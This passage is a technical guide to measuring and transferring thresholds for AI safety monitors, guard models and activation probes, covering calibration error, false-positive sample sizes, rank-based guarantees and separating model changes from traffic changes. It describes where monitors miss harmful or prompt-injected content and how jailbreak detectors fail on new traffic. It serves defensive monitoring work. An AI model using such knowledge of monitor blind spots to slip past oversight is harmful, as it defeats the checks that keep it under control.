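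When harm is rare, the calibration part of the Brier score also stays small if all predictions are too low, because it can't exceed the prevalence. Log loss for a harmful item is −ln p, where p is the predicted probability of harm, so it grows without limit as p approaches zero. That makes log loss more sensitive to confident misses, but a few mislabelled items can also dominate it.

### Signed error near the threshold

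The simplest way to make calibration error useful here is to measure it near the old threshold and keep its sign. The operator takes the items scoring close to that threshold and subtracts their mean predicted probability from the share that are harmful. A positive result means items near the threshold are more likely to be harmful than they were on the source model, so the threshold is probably too high. A negative result suggests it is too low.

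The table shows the expected result for 10,000 items, 100 of them harmful. The band covers scores within 0.2 of the threshold, which correspond to predictions between about 6% and 18%.

| Model | Items in the band | Harmful items predicted | Harmful items found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 121 | 13 | 13 |
| (a) All scores rise by 1 | 663 | 71 | 4 |
| (b) All scores fall by 1 | 22 | 2 | 15 |
| (c) All scores double | 404 | 44 | 1 |
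| (d) Harmful mean falls to 1.5 | 120 | 12 | 11 |

This check reveals the failure in (b), where the ECE was only 0.008. About 70% of the items in the band are harmful, but the old formula predicts 11%. The operator needs to label only 22 items to see this, provided they are all the items in the band or a random sample of them. The check also works on unflagged traffic just below the threshold, which reviewers would otherwise never see.

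Calibration error misses the failure in (d), where the predictions are too low for most scores and too high for the highest ones, but happen to be almost right at the threshold. An operator still needs a measure of separation, such as AUROC or the TPR at a refitted threshold.

Like ECE, the signed error depends on prevalence. If the operator fits the probabilities on balanced data, the predicted probability at the same threshold is 92%, but at 1% prevalence only 11% of the items at that threshold are harmful. The operator can avoid a false alarm by testing at the prevalence used for fitting, or by correcting the predicted log-odds for the known difference in prevalence.

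### An audit across 380 pairs of domains

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) reports ECE, AUROC and the achieved FPR of a transferred threshold together. The study uses a simple probe to detect violations of written rules, such as limits on how long a company may keep personal data. The probe scores each new case along the line between Llama 3.2 1B's average activations on compliant cases and its average activations on violating ones.

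They did this separately for 20 regulatory domains, including health privacy, finance and platform policies. In each domain, they also fitted a threshold and used Platt scaling to convert scores to probabilities. Then they applied each domain's detector to the other 19, giving 380 ordered pairs. The language model stayed the same and only the domain changed, so the results show what can happen to a transferred threshold but not how often a model update causes it.

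| Measure | Same domain | Different domain |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.952 | 0.943 |
| ECE | 0.023 | 0.156 |
| ECE, 95th percentile of pairs | | 0.40 |
| FPR at a threshold set for 5% | 5% | median 7% |
| FPR at that threshold, 95th percentile of pairs | | 26% to 31% |
| Accuracy at a threshold midway between the classes | 0.903 | 0.880 |

AUROC fell by less than 0.01 on average and never dropped below 0.79, while ECE rose almost sevenfold. Judged by AUROC alone, the detectors would have seemed to transfer almost perfectly. The typical FPR was also close to its target, but at their worst the detectors flagged more than a quarter of compliant cases. Average accuracy fell by only about two percentage points, so it didn't reveal these failures either.

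Half of the cases in each domain were violations, which is the setting where ECE works best. In traffic with few violations, the same errors could have produced a much smaller ECE. Sadhu and colleagues report the distributions of ECE and FPR separately, so it is unclear whether the pairs with the highest ECE also had the most false alarms. The test sets had only 16 to 100 pairs of cases per domain. One false alarm among 16 compliant cases is an FPR of 6%, so chance accounts for some of the spread.

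The audit also includes guard models trained to detect harmful content, not breaches of regulations. One of these, Qwen3Guard, fits the pattern of target (b). It ranked the compliance cases well, with an AUROC of 0.908, but at its original threshold it caught only about 8% of violations, with an FPR of 0.2%. When Sadhu and colleagues fitted a threshold to each domain, its F1 score rose from 0.16 to 0.80.

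### A simulation of changing activations

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, tested whether a frozen classifier's confidence would reveal that it had stopped working. They trained a linear classifier to detect toxic comments from a language model's activations, scaled to a length of 1. Their data were 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic. They imitated model updates by adding random noise to the test activations and rescaling them, without updating any model.

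With enough noise, AUROC fell from 85% to 50%, the level of random guessing. Mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors had confidence above 0.8. (Two other figures in the study, an accuracy of 51.7% and confident errors on 38.4% of all items, would put this share nearer 80%.) The confidence version of ECE rose from 1.2% to 22.6% at the highest noise level.

Mean confidence can be monitored without labels, but here it gave little sign of a complete failure. A linear classifier gives a confident answer for any score far from its cut-off, and random noise changes which side of the cut-off an item falls on without systematically moving scores towards it. AUROC and ECE both revealed the failure, but they need labels.

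The study's most striking claim is that this collapse takes a change of only about 1° in the direction of the activations. The description of the noise contradicts this. Sahoo and colleagues add noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of d coordinates, where d is 896 or 1,024. The length of the whole noise vector is therefore about

0.02 × √d

which is 0.60 for 896 coordinates and 0.64 for 1,024. Random noise in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the original vector, which has length 1. The angle between old and new is then about arctan(0.60) = 31° or arctan(0.64) = 33°. The study's own estimate of signal against noise uses d × 0.02² = 0.36, which is the square of the length 0.60.

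An angle of about 1° does fit a second kind of drift in the study, which adds the same vector of length 0.02 to every item. But apart from the effect of rescaling, this drift shifts all of a linear classifier's scores by the same amount, so it should hardly change AUROC. This makes the reported fall in AUROC to around 50% at larger drift sizes hard to explain.

The simulation is good evidence that a broken classifier can remain confident, but weak evidence about how fragile classifiers are under real updates, which Sahoo and colleagues caution may change activations differently. The frozen probes that Lee and colleagues tested on fine-tuned models all kept an AUROC of at least 0.75.

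### Calibration of guard models

Guard models are often poorly calibrated even before anything changes. In 2024, Liu and colleagues measured the confidence version of ECE for nine guards on 12 public datasets. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for guards classifying prompts and 11.4% for guards classifying responses. Most guards were overconfident, with confidence above 90% on most of their predictions. Newer guards have since replaced many of these, but the results show how much ECE depends on the test data. The original Llama Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation dataset and 68.1% on a set of harmful requests from HarmBench.

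WildGuard also combined good classification with poor calibration. On prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, it had an F1 score of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%.

More recent results suggest that calibration matters when the threshold is fixed. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Qwen3Guard had a higher average AUPRC than LLaDA-Guard (0.941 vs. 0.927), but a lower F1 score at a fixed threshold of 0.5 (0.828 vs. 0.849). LLaDA-Guard's better calibration (an ECE of 0.088 vs. 0.138) could explain the reversal, although a comparison of two guards can't prove it.

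Hu's results show that a lower ECE doesn't reliably mean fewer errors. The table covers four guard models and two general-purpose language models, all used as moderators on balanced data. The guards' figures leave out one of the seven benchmarks, which tests moral judgement rather than content safety.

| Moderator | FPR | Share of harmful items missed | ECE (confidence version) |
|---|---|---|---|
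| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.076 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.092 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.155 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.178 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.127 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 |

Among the guards, Aegis has the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) but the highest false positive rate. OLMo has a lower ECE than Llama Guard 3 but higher false positive and false negative rates. OLMo is also the best calibrated of the five general-purpose models in the main ranking, yet it missed more than half of the harmful items.

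Hu also calculated ECE separately for harmful and harmless items. Llama 3.1 had an ECE of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones, while OLMo had 0.310 and 0.063. The separate figures show the direction of the errors, which a single ECE does not. But calculating them requires the same labels as the FPR and TPR, which show the direction more plainly.

Hu then reduced the ECE of the general-purpose models by temperature scaling, which divides every log-odds by one fitted constant, the temperature. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. No decision changed, because Hu's moderators flag at a probability of 0.5, which is log-odds of zero, and dividing by the temperature doesn't move any log-odds across zero.

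The same correction changes which items get flagged at any other threshold. Suppose a provider improves a guard's calibration by applying a temperature of 6, and a customer keeps a threshold of 0.9. An item that used to score 0.99 now scores 0.68, so the guard no longer flags it. Only items that used to score above 0.999998 still pass 0.9. The provider could truthfully report a lower ECE and an unchanged AUROC, even though this customer's filter now misses nearly everything it used to catch.

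## How many harmless examples the measurement needs

A false positive rate (FPR) of 1% is hard to measure because it produces few flags. Suppose an operator scores 500 harmless items on the target model and the old threshold flags five of them. The measured FPR is 1%, but the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%. If the true rate were at the upper end, there would be a 2.5% chance of five or fewer flags. If it were at the lower end, there would be a 2.5% chance of five or more.

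Five hundred harmless examples are enough to reveal a gross failure. At the highest FPR that Shire and Kim measured, 15.12%, the classifier would flag about 76 of them. An increase from 1% to 2% is much harder to detect, because seven flags are nearly as likely at a true rate of 2% as at 1%.

Published rates can come from even fewer harmless examples. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports an FPR of 0.42% for its guard model, which is one flag among 238 harmless items. The exact interval is 0.01% to 2.3%. The formula based on the normal distribution would give −0.4% to 1.2%, but a rate can't be negative, and the upper end is far too low. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against that formula for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items. When flags are rare, even a few thousand items can be too few.

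### A planning rule

Berlin, whose paper is about mapping every score to an FPR, derives a simple rule for the number of harmless items. If the true FPR is p and the items are independent, the measured FPR has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of measurements fall within two standard deviations of p. When p is small, 1 − p is close to 1, so the half-width of that range is about

2√(p/n)

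The operator chooses a relative half-width r, such as 25% of p, and sets 2√(p/n) equal to rp. Solving for n gives

n = 4/(r²p)

| Target FPR | r = 50% | r = 25% | r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,600 | 6,400 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 | 400,000 |
| Expected flags | 16 | 64 | 400 |

The last row is the same for every target, because n × p = 4/r². The precision depends on the number of flags, and a stricter threshold needs more items only because it flags a smaller share of them. An operator with thresholds at 0.1%, 1% and 10% therefore needs enough items for the 0.1% threshold.

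In Berlin's own test on credit card data, a threshold meant to flag 0.01% of harmless transactions flagged 13 of 139,315, or 0.0093%. That is within about 7% of the target, but the exact confidence interval runs from 0.0050% to 0.0160%, so the close agreement was partly luck.

Nobody has to label 64,000 items by hand. If harmful items are rare, nearly all of a random sample of traffic is harmless, and reviewers only need to check the flagged items. They can't skip this check at a strict threshold, because correctly flagged harmful items would noticeably inflate the measured FPR. For example, if 0.1% of traffic is harmful and the classifier catches 75% of it, those catches add 0.075 percentage points to the flag rate, so an FPR of 0.1% would appear to be about 0.175%.

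### Setting a threshold and checking it

The planning rule applies to checking a threshold that is already fixed. Setting the threshold adds a separate uncertainty. If the operator sets it at the tenth-highest of 1,000 harmless scores, a different 1,000 examples would have given a different threshold, so its true FPR depends on which examples were sampled.

If no scores are tied, the true false positive rate of a threshold set at the k-th highest of n harmless scores follows a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution, with mean k/(n + 1). For the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores, the mean is 1.0% and the middle 95% of the distribution runs from about 0.5% to 1.7%.

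Checking the threshold on fresh items adds more sampling error. If the operator sets the threshold with 1,000 harmless items and tests it on another 1,000, the test will usually produce between 3 and 20 flags, even if nothing has changed. An operator who measures an FPR of 1.8% after an update therefore can't yet attribute that rate to the update.

In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) varied the number of harmless emails used to set a phishing classifier's threshold, aiming for an FPR of at most 1%. With 100 emails, the achieved FPR averaged 0.6% with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, so the FPR from a single sample could easily exceed the target. The standard deviation fell to 0.3 points with 500 emails and 0.2 with 1,000. It was zero with 2,000 because that was the whole set, so every sample was identical.

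They recommend at least 1,000 harmless examples. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests about the same number, but for a target of 90% coverage, where actual coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%. For a classifier, this corresponds to an FPR of 8% to 12% with a target of 10%. With the same number of examples and a target of 1%, the relative error is three times as large.

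More harmless examples don't help if the classifier gives too few distinct scores. When Bista and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 for a probability of phishing, it returned only 11 different values. A threshold meant to give an FPR of 1%, set on a validation set with 1,705 harmless emails, gave 4.0%. The likely cause is a large group of emails tied at the threshold score, which the classifier must flag together or not at all. Sampling error is far too small to explain the difference. A stricter rule that left out the tied emails gave an FPR of 0.8%, but recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%.

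### A guarantee from ranked scores

An operator may want a threshold whose true FPR stays below a limit α with high probability, not just on average. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to choose such a threshold, whatever the shape of the score distribution.

In the simplest case, the threshold is the highest of n harmless scores. Let q be the score that a fraction α of all harmless items exceed.

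1. The true FPR is above α only if the threshold is below q.
2. The threshold is the highest score, so it is below q only if all n scores are below q.
3. Each score is below q with probability 1 − α. If the scores are independent, all of them are below q with probability (1 − α)ⁿ.
4. For 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 0.05, which means that n must be at least log(0.05)/log(1 − α).

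| Limit on the FPR (α) | Items for 95% confidence | Items for 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 22 |
| 5% | 59 | 45 |
| 1% | 299 | 230 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2,302 |

With fewer items than the minimum, even a threshold set at the highest observed score is too low to give the guarantee, so the only safe threshold is one that flags nothing. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) applies the 90% minimums of 45 and 22 in a content moderation system.

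These are bare minimums, and a threshold at the highest score misses many attacks. With more items, the operator can move down the ranking. The true FPR at the k-th highest score exceeds α only if fewer than k of the n scores lie above q, which has the probability

P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ k − 1)

The operator chooses the largest k that keeps this value at or below 0.05. The next table applies this rule to a limit of 1%. Its last column gives the true positive rate (TPR) at the expected FPR on the worked example's source model.

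| Harmless items | Rank of the threshold | Expected true FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | Highest | 0.33% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 5th highest | 0.50% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 84th highest | 0.84% | 73% |

A threshold with an FPR of exactly 1% would have a TPR of 75%, so the guarantee lowers the TPR by 14 percentage points with 299 items and by only two with 10,000. The ordinary percentile rule avoids this loss but gives no guarantee. With 1,000 items, a threshold at the tenth-highest score has a true FPR above 1% in 46% of draws.

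A weaker guarantee needs fewer items. It limits the FPR to α only on average over all the samples the operator might have drawn, and a 1% limit takes 99 items. But a threshold set at the highest of 99 scores has a true FPR above 1% in 37% of draws and above 3% in 5% of them. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, object that an average over many hypothetical operators gives little assurance to an operator with only one sample, which may be unlucky. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, test both kinds of guarantee and prefer the stronger one when a single violation has serious consequences and there is enough data.

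Both guarantees assume that future harmless scores come from the same distribution as those used to set the threshold. Changing the model breaks this assumption. Suppose a threshold certified for a 1% FPR on the source model has a true FPR of 0.5% there. If every score rises by 1, as in target (a), the FPR becomes 5.8%. Bista and colleagues bound the FPR under a changed distribution by α plus the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. For target (a) that distance is 38%, so the bound is 39%, which is too loose to be useful. The operator has to score harmless items on the target model and apply the ranking rule again.

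The assumption also fails when the traffic changes. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), thresholds that flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless messages from one collection flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of another.

The same formula applies when the FPR looks suspiciously low. If the true FPR is still 1%, 299 independent harmless items will produce no flags only 5% of the time, so an operator who sees none has good evidence that the FPR has fallen, as in target (b). Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reaches the same number for tests of a model's own behaviour, where 299 prompts without a harmful response are evidence against a harm rate of 1%.

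### What counts as one item

An item should be the thing on which a false alarm costs something. If one flag interrupts a whole conversation or stops an agent's task, the operator needs the share of harmless conversations or tasks with at least one flag. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, shows how far this can be from the rate per message. If each of m chances has an FPR of p and the chances are independent, the share of harmless tasks with a flag is

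1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

If false alarms are independent and occur on 5% of harmless messages, the monitor flags 40% of harmless tasks with ten messages and 64% of those with 20. But false alarms within a task are rarely independent. For ten-message tasks, the share flagged could be as low as 5% if the same tasks trigger every false alarm, or as high as 50% if no two false alarms fall in the same task. The operator can't work out the share from the per-message rate, however many messages they score.

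To fix this, the operator can keep only the highest score from each harmless conversation and apply the ranking rule to these maximum scores. Schirmer and colleagues count false alarms in a similar way, with one error for each safe sequence in which any step crosses the threshold.

Messages from one conversation also provide less evidence than the same number of messages from separate conversations. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, measured how strongly consecutive turns resemble each other in 202 conversations between people and language models. The standard correction is

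effective n = n × (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between one turn and the next. For measures that accumulate over a conversation, ρ averaged 0.928, and 11,639 pairs of turns were worth only about 435 independent ones. For a measure that looked only at the change between neighbouring turns, ρ was 0.057 and the effective number was 10,394. A monitor that rereads the whole conversation at each turn may well be closer to the first case.

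Schessl recommends calculating intervals by resampling whole conversations, which keeps related turns together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for the standard error that also accounts for related items within a group. If items in a group always agree, each group counts as one item, and if they are unrelated, the formula gives the ordinary standard error.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tests a guardrail on 192 harmless replies from an AI agent. The replies came from only 24 request templates, so the study resamples templates rather than individual replies. In the worst case, where replies to one template always get the same decision, the test contains only 24 independent items. Even with no false alarms, that is too few to rule out an FPR of 10% at 95% confidence, which takes 29 independent items. The study also keeps the threshold fixed while resampling,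 so its intervals include the uncertainty from testing the threshold but not from setting it.

### Gao's four tests

Gao applied the ranking rule to probes in four settings, using separate data to choose and test each threshold. In the table, "harmless" means that the event the probe predicts did not happen. The model stayed the same throughout, so an operator faces these difficulties even before any update.

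| Setting | Event the probe predicts | Harmless items for setting the threshold | AUROC | FPR and TPR at 5% limit | FPR and TPR at 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | The input is high-stakes | 69 | 0.945 | 1.0%, 50% | 2.0%, 65% |
| LASR | The model will refuse | 372 | 0.934 | 1.8%, 72% | 8.7%, 78% |
| AgentDojo | An agent will obey an attacker's hidden instruction | 100 | 0.803 | 0%, 5% | 18.7%, 53% |
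| ST-WebAgentBench | A web agent will fail its task | 23 | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |

The first row shows how a small sample can make the threshold too strict. With 69 harmless items and a 5% limit, the threshold had to be the highest of the 69 scores. At that threshold, the FPR was 1.0%, well below the limit, but the classifier missed half of the high-stakes inputs.

In AgentDojo, an agent based on Qwen2.5 7B read a tool's output that contained an attacker's instruction, and a probe predicted whether the agent would carry it out. The agent made ten attempts at each case. Gao used the highest score among a case's safe attempts to measure false alarms, and the highest score among its unsafe attempts to measure detections. A case with both kinds of attempt counted in both groups.

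A second AgentDojo probe, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts, but at the 5% limit it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. This is possible because the AUROC was measured on single attempts, while the threshold had to be the second-highest of the maximum scores from 100 cases.

The number of attempts per case changed the results too. With one attempt per case, a monitor that read only the visible text caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases at the 5% limit. With ten attempts and a newly set threshold, it caught 2 of 38.

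At the 10% limit, the probe in the table gave false alarms on 14 of 75 harmless cases (18.7%). The text monitor gave 15 (20.0%), as did a combination of the probe and the monitor. Gao calculates that if the harmless scores had the same distribution in both sets of data, there would be only a 0.2% chance of 14 or more false alarms, even allowing for luck in setting the threshold. Gao concludes that the distributions differed. But several cases can share one user task, so they may be less independent than the calculation assumes, and chance may explain more of the excess.

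Gao set no threshold on ST-WebAgentBench because its 23 harmless items are fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% limit. The test data included only 28 harmless task templates, even though they contained 2,237 scores from 173 runs. A percentile rule would have produced a threshold from the 23 items without warning the operator that there were too few.

An overall rate can also hide large differences between groups. Both of the text monitor's false alarms at the 5% limit were in AgentDojo's Slack tasks, where its FPR was 14%, compared with 2.7% overall. An operator who wants a guarantee for each group needs enough harmless items in each. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) divides the permitted chance of error by the number of groups, so that all the guarantees hold at the same time. With ten languages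 and a limit of 1%, each language would need 528 harmless items instead of 299.

### The same limits on detection

The number of harmful examples limits the precision of the TPR estimate in the same way. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026), some guard models flagged none of 51 harmful instructions, but their true TPR could still have been as high as 7%. In Gao's AgentDojo test, the text monitor caught 22 of 38 unsafe cases (58%) at the 10% limit, with an exact interval of 41% to 74%.

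The numbers needed are smaller than for the FPR, because a TPR is rarely close to zero and operators usually care about its absolute error. For a half-width of h, the normal approximation gives

n = 4 × TPR × (1 − TPR)/h²

Measuring a TPR of 75% to within 10 percentage points takes 75 harmful items, and measuring it to within five takes 300. The harmful items must be independent too, because 300 rewordings of one attack may provide little more information than one item.

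The number of harmless items also matters when TPR is measured at a refitted threshold. Duan reports TPR at 1% FPR on test sets with at most about 150 harmless items, so the top one or two harmless scores determine the threshold. If the threshold is set at the second-highest of 150 scores, the true FPR could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 3.7%. In the worked example, that range of FPRs corresponds to TPRs from 52% to 89%, even with unlimited harmful items. By comparison, Duan's median losses after updates were 3 to 12 percentage points, depending on the kind of content monitored. Taking medians over hundreds of probes removes some of the noise, but not the part that comes from testing those probes on the same few harmless items.

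## Telling a change of model from a change of traffic

The false positive rate (FPR) at a threshold depends on both the model and the harmless prompts people send, so a threshold can fail even when the model stays the same. Sadhu and colleagues' detectors and Gao's probes both exceeded their nominal FPR on new data, although the model had not changed.

Suppose an operator set a threshold for a 1% FPR in January, replaced the model in June and measured an FPR of 6.5% in July. The traffic may also have changed in those six months, for example because the new model launched alongside a product that brought in different users. The operator can't tell from these two figures whether the model, the traffic or both raised the rate.

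### The four-cell test

To find out, the operator can run old and new traffic through both the old and the new model:

1. Collect harmless prompts from the period when the threshold was chosen (old traffic). Leave out the prompts used to set it, because their FPR is 1% by construction.
2. Collect harmless prompts from after the change (new traffic), using the same rule to decide what counts as harmless.
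3. Score both sets on both models with the same classifier.
4. Count the flags at the old threshold in each of the four cells.

If the operator has replaced a guard model, the two models are the old and new versions of the guard, and both take the same text as input.

Here is an invented example with 10,000 harmless prompts from each period.

| FPR at the old threshold | Old traffic | New traffic |
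|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| New model | 2.0% | 6.5% |

The new traffic raises the FPR 2.5-fold on the old model, and the new model doubles it on the old traffic. If the two effects were independent, they would roughly multiply, giving 1.0% × 2.5 × 2 = 5.0%. The measured rate is 1.3 times that. The excess is an interaction, meaning that the new model raises the FPR more on the new traffic (2.6-fold) than on the old (twofold).

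Adding percentage points instead of multiplying would predict only 3.5% and make the interaction look larger. Multiplying is usually the better rule when rates are low. If harmless scores were normally distributed, and the new traffic and the new model each raised them all by a fixed amount, the combined FPR would be 4.6%.

To find the cause of an interaction, the operator can break the prompts down by kind. In this example there are two.

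| Kind of prompt | Share of old traffic | Share of new traffic | FPR on old model | FPR on new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 60% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Computer security | 10% | 40% | 5.5% | 15.5% |

Each overall rate is an average of these rates, weighted by each prompt type's share of traffic. For the new model on new traffic, it is 0.6 × 0.5% + 0.4 × 15.5% = 6.5%. The new model doesn't change the FPR on ordinary prompts, but nearly triples it on security questions, which are now four times as common.

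The breakdown is also stronger evidence than the interaction itself, which combines the sampling errors of all four cells. For low rates, the standard error of the interaction's logarithm is about

√(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

where a, b, c and d are the numbers of flags in the four cells. With 100, 250, 200 and 650 flags this is 0.14, so the 95% interval around 1.3 runs from about 1.0 to 1.7. Even 10,000 prompts from each period barely establish the interaction. (The formula treats the four counts as independent. The true interval is probably narrower, because both models read the same prompts.) Among the 4,000 security questions in the new traffic, by contrast, flags rise from 220 to 620, which is far beyond chance.

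The same rise from 1.0% to 6.5% could have other explanations.

| Old model, new traffic | New model, old traffic | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | 1.0% | The traffic. Going back to the old model would not help. |
| 1.0% | 6.5% | The model. The stored prompts reproduce the whole problem. |
| 1.0% | 1.0% | Only the combination. The stored prompts miss the problem. |

The last pattern can arise when users start sending a new kind of prompt that the old model would have scored normally. An operator who only reruns old prompts through the new model would conclude that the threshold still works.

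The two changes can also cancel out. If new traffic raises the FPR fourfold and the new model cuts it to a quarter, the measured rate stays near 1%. The new model's low FPR on old traffic would still show that scores had fallen.

The operator needs access to the old model to fill the cell for the old model on new traffic. If the provider has withdrawn it, saved scores for the old prompts still give the first column, but the operator can't divide the rest of the rise, from 2.0% to 6.5% in the example, between the traffic and the interaction. Running a sample of current prompts through both models during the rollout avoids this.

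### An interaction in real models

Shire and Kim ran the same prompts through the model before and after each update, so their main results compare two models on old traffic. They also tried their probes on a second kind of traffic, the 250 XSTest prompts that sound dangerous but are safe.

When Phi-3.5 mini replaced Phi-3 mini, the FPR rose 1.17-fold on ordinary harmless prompts but 2.18-fold on XSTest. The ratio of these increases, the interaction factor, is about 1.9. An operator who checked only ordinary prompts would have seen little change, while users asking innocent but alarming-sounding questions would have had about twice as many false alarms. The interval for the XSTest figure, 1.87 to 2.73, includes uncertainty from the choice of prompts used to set the threshold, but not from the choice of the 250 test prompts.

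Interactions can also go in the opposite direction. After the update from version 0.1 to 0.2 of Mistral 7B Instruct, the FPR fell by about 95% on ordinary prompts but by only 74% on XSTest.

Changes of traffic and of model can also both have large effects. A probe halfway through the layers of the original Mistral 7B, with its threshold set for a 1% FPR, flagged 5.3% of the XSTest prompts before any update. It flagged 48% on the instruction-tuned version.

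An update can also change how software presents a prompt to the model. Chat models receive prompts inside a template, which may include standing instructions (a system prompt). Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's template adds a default system prompt that Llama 3 8B Instruct's lacks, and Qwen2.5 changes the wording of Qwen2's. When Shire and Kim moved from the OLMo 2 base model to its first fine-tuned version, they also switched from plain text to a chat template, and the FPR rose almost sixfold. They can't say how much of the rise came from the template.

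An operator can treat the template as part of the new model if the two will always be deployed together. The operator can separate their effects by also running the new model with the old template, if the model accepts that format.

### How much traffic alone can do

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured the effect of traffic on detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. They used four language models and five detectors, and each detector read the same model before and after the traffic changed. Four of the detectors use the model's internals:

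- MTK compares a prompt's activations with those of 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts, layer by layer.
- GradSafe compares gradients, which describe how the model's weights would change in training on a prompt, with those of safe and unsafe examples.
- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the activations.
- The fourth is an ordinary linear probe.

The fifth detector is a baseline that measures perplexity, or how improbable the text of the prompt is.

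Tehabsim and colleagues used 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, to set a threshold for a 5% FPR for each combination of detector and model. They then tested each threshold on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat, two collections of messages from real chatbot users. The table gives the FPRs on ToxicChat.

| Detector | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B |
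|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

The FPR exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations, and it did so in 19 of the 20 on WildChat too. The exception both times was HiddenDetect on Mistral, where the FPR was well below the target.

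Chance explains some of the smaller excesses. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that, with a threshold based on only 200 prompts, an FPR of up to about 9% would be unsurprising even if the traffic had not changed. Sixteen of the 20 figures in the table are higher. When they set MTK's threshold on equally small samples from ToxicChat, the FPR was lower than with the Dolly threshold, so the small sample can't be the main cause. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference, so a few suspicious messages don't explain the excess either.

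Part of the gap for MTK and the linear probe may come from their reference data, which includes 300 harmless prompts from Dolly. Other Dolly prompts therefore probably score as unusually safe, which lowers the threshold. But the perplexity baseline has no reference prompts, and its FPR was still 2.4 to 3.5 times the target, depending on the model.

These results help in interpreting a high FPR after a model update. If an operator set the threshold on curated prompts and then measured a 15% FPR on live traffic with a new model, the rise would be well within the range that a change of traffic alone caused here. Thresholds transferred better between the two real-user collections than from Dolly to either of them, though still imperfectly.

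Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, found a similar failure with images. They asked seven vision-language models whether an input was safe, and set thresholds for a 5% FPR on training data from the UnsafeBench benchmark. On UnsafeBench test data, the average FPR was 5.4% to 6.0%, depending on which wording of the question they used or whether they averaged the scores from 15 wordings. On a second benchmark, HoliSafe-Bench, it was 16.2% to 17.4%. Calibrating the scores with UnsafeBench labels did not fix this, and the FPR was still 17.4% or 19.5%. The instructions to the models also differed slightly between benchmarks, so the traffic was not the only thing that changed.

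*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) reports a more extreme case. Schwarz trained a probe on each of five language models, then changed only the harmless prompts, keeping each model, probe and threshold fixed. On XSTest, the probes wrongly blocked between 0 and 3 of 250 prompts (at most 1.2%). On a set called Twin-70, they wrongly blocked between 48 and 69 of 70 (69% to 99%).

Each harmless prompt in Twin-70 has a harmful partner on the same topic. For example, the harmless prompt might ask for help analysing malware during an authorised investigation, and the harmful one for help deploying it. The probes also caught 94% to 100% of the harmful partners, so they would have looked excellent if tested only on the true positive rate (TPR).

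Schwarz set the thresholds to catch about 95% of harmful prompts, so there was no nominal FPR to preserve. The scores also ranked prompts less accurately on Twin-70, where AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.86, down from at least 0.996 on the original kind of data. Even with thresholds refitted on other pairs from Twin-70, the average of the two error rates was 23% to 33%. Twin-70 is a deliberately hard test, since language models wrote the candidate pairs and Schwarz selected from them by hand. Real traffic would rarely consist entirely of such prompts, but a new product for security researchers or content moderators could bring in many of them.

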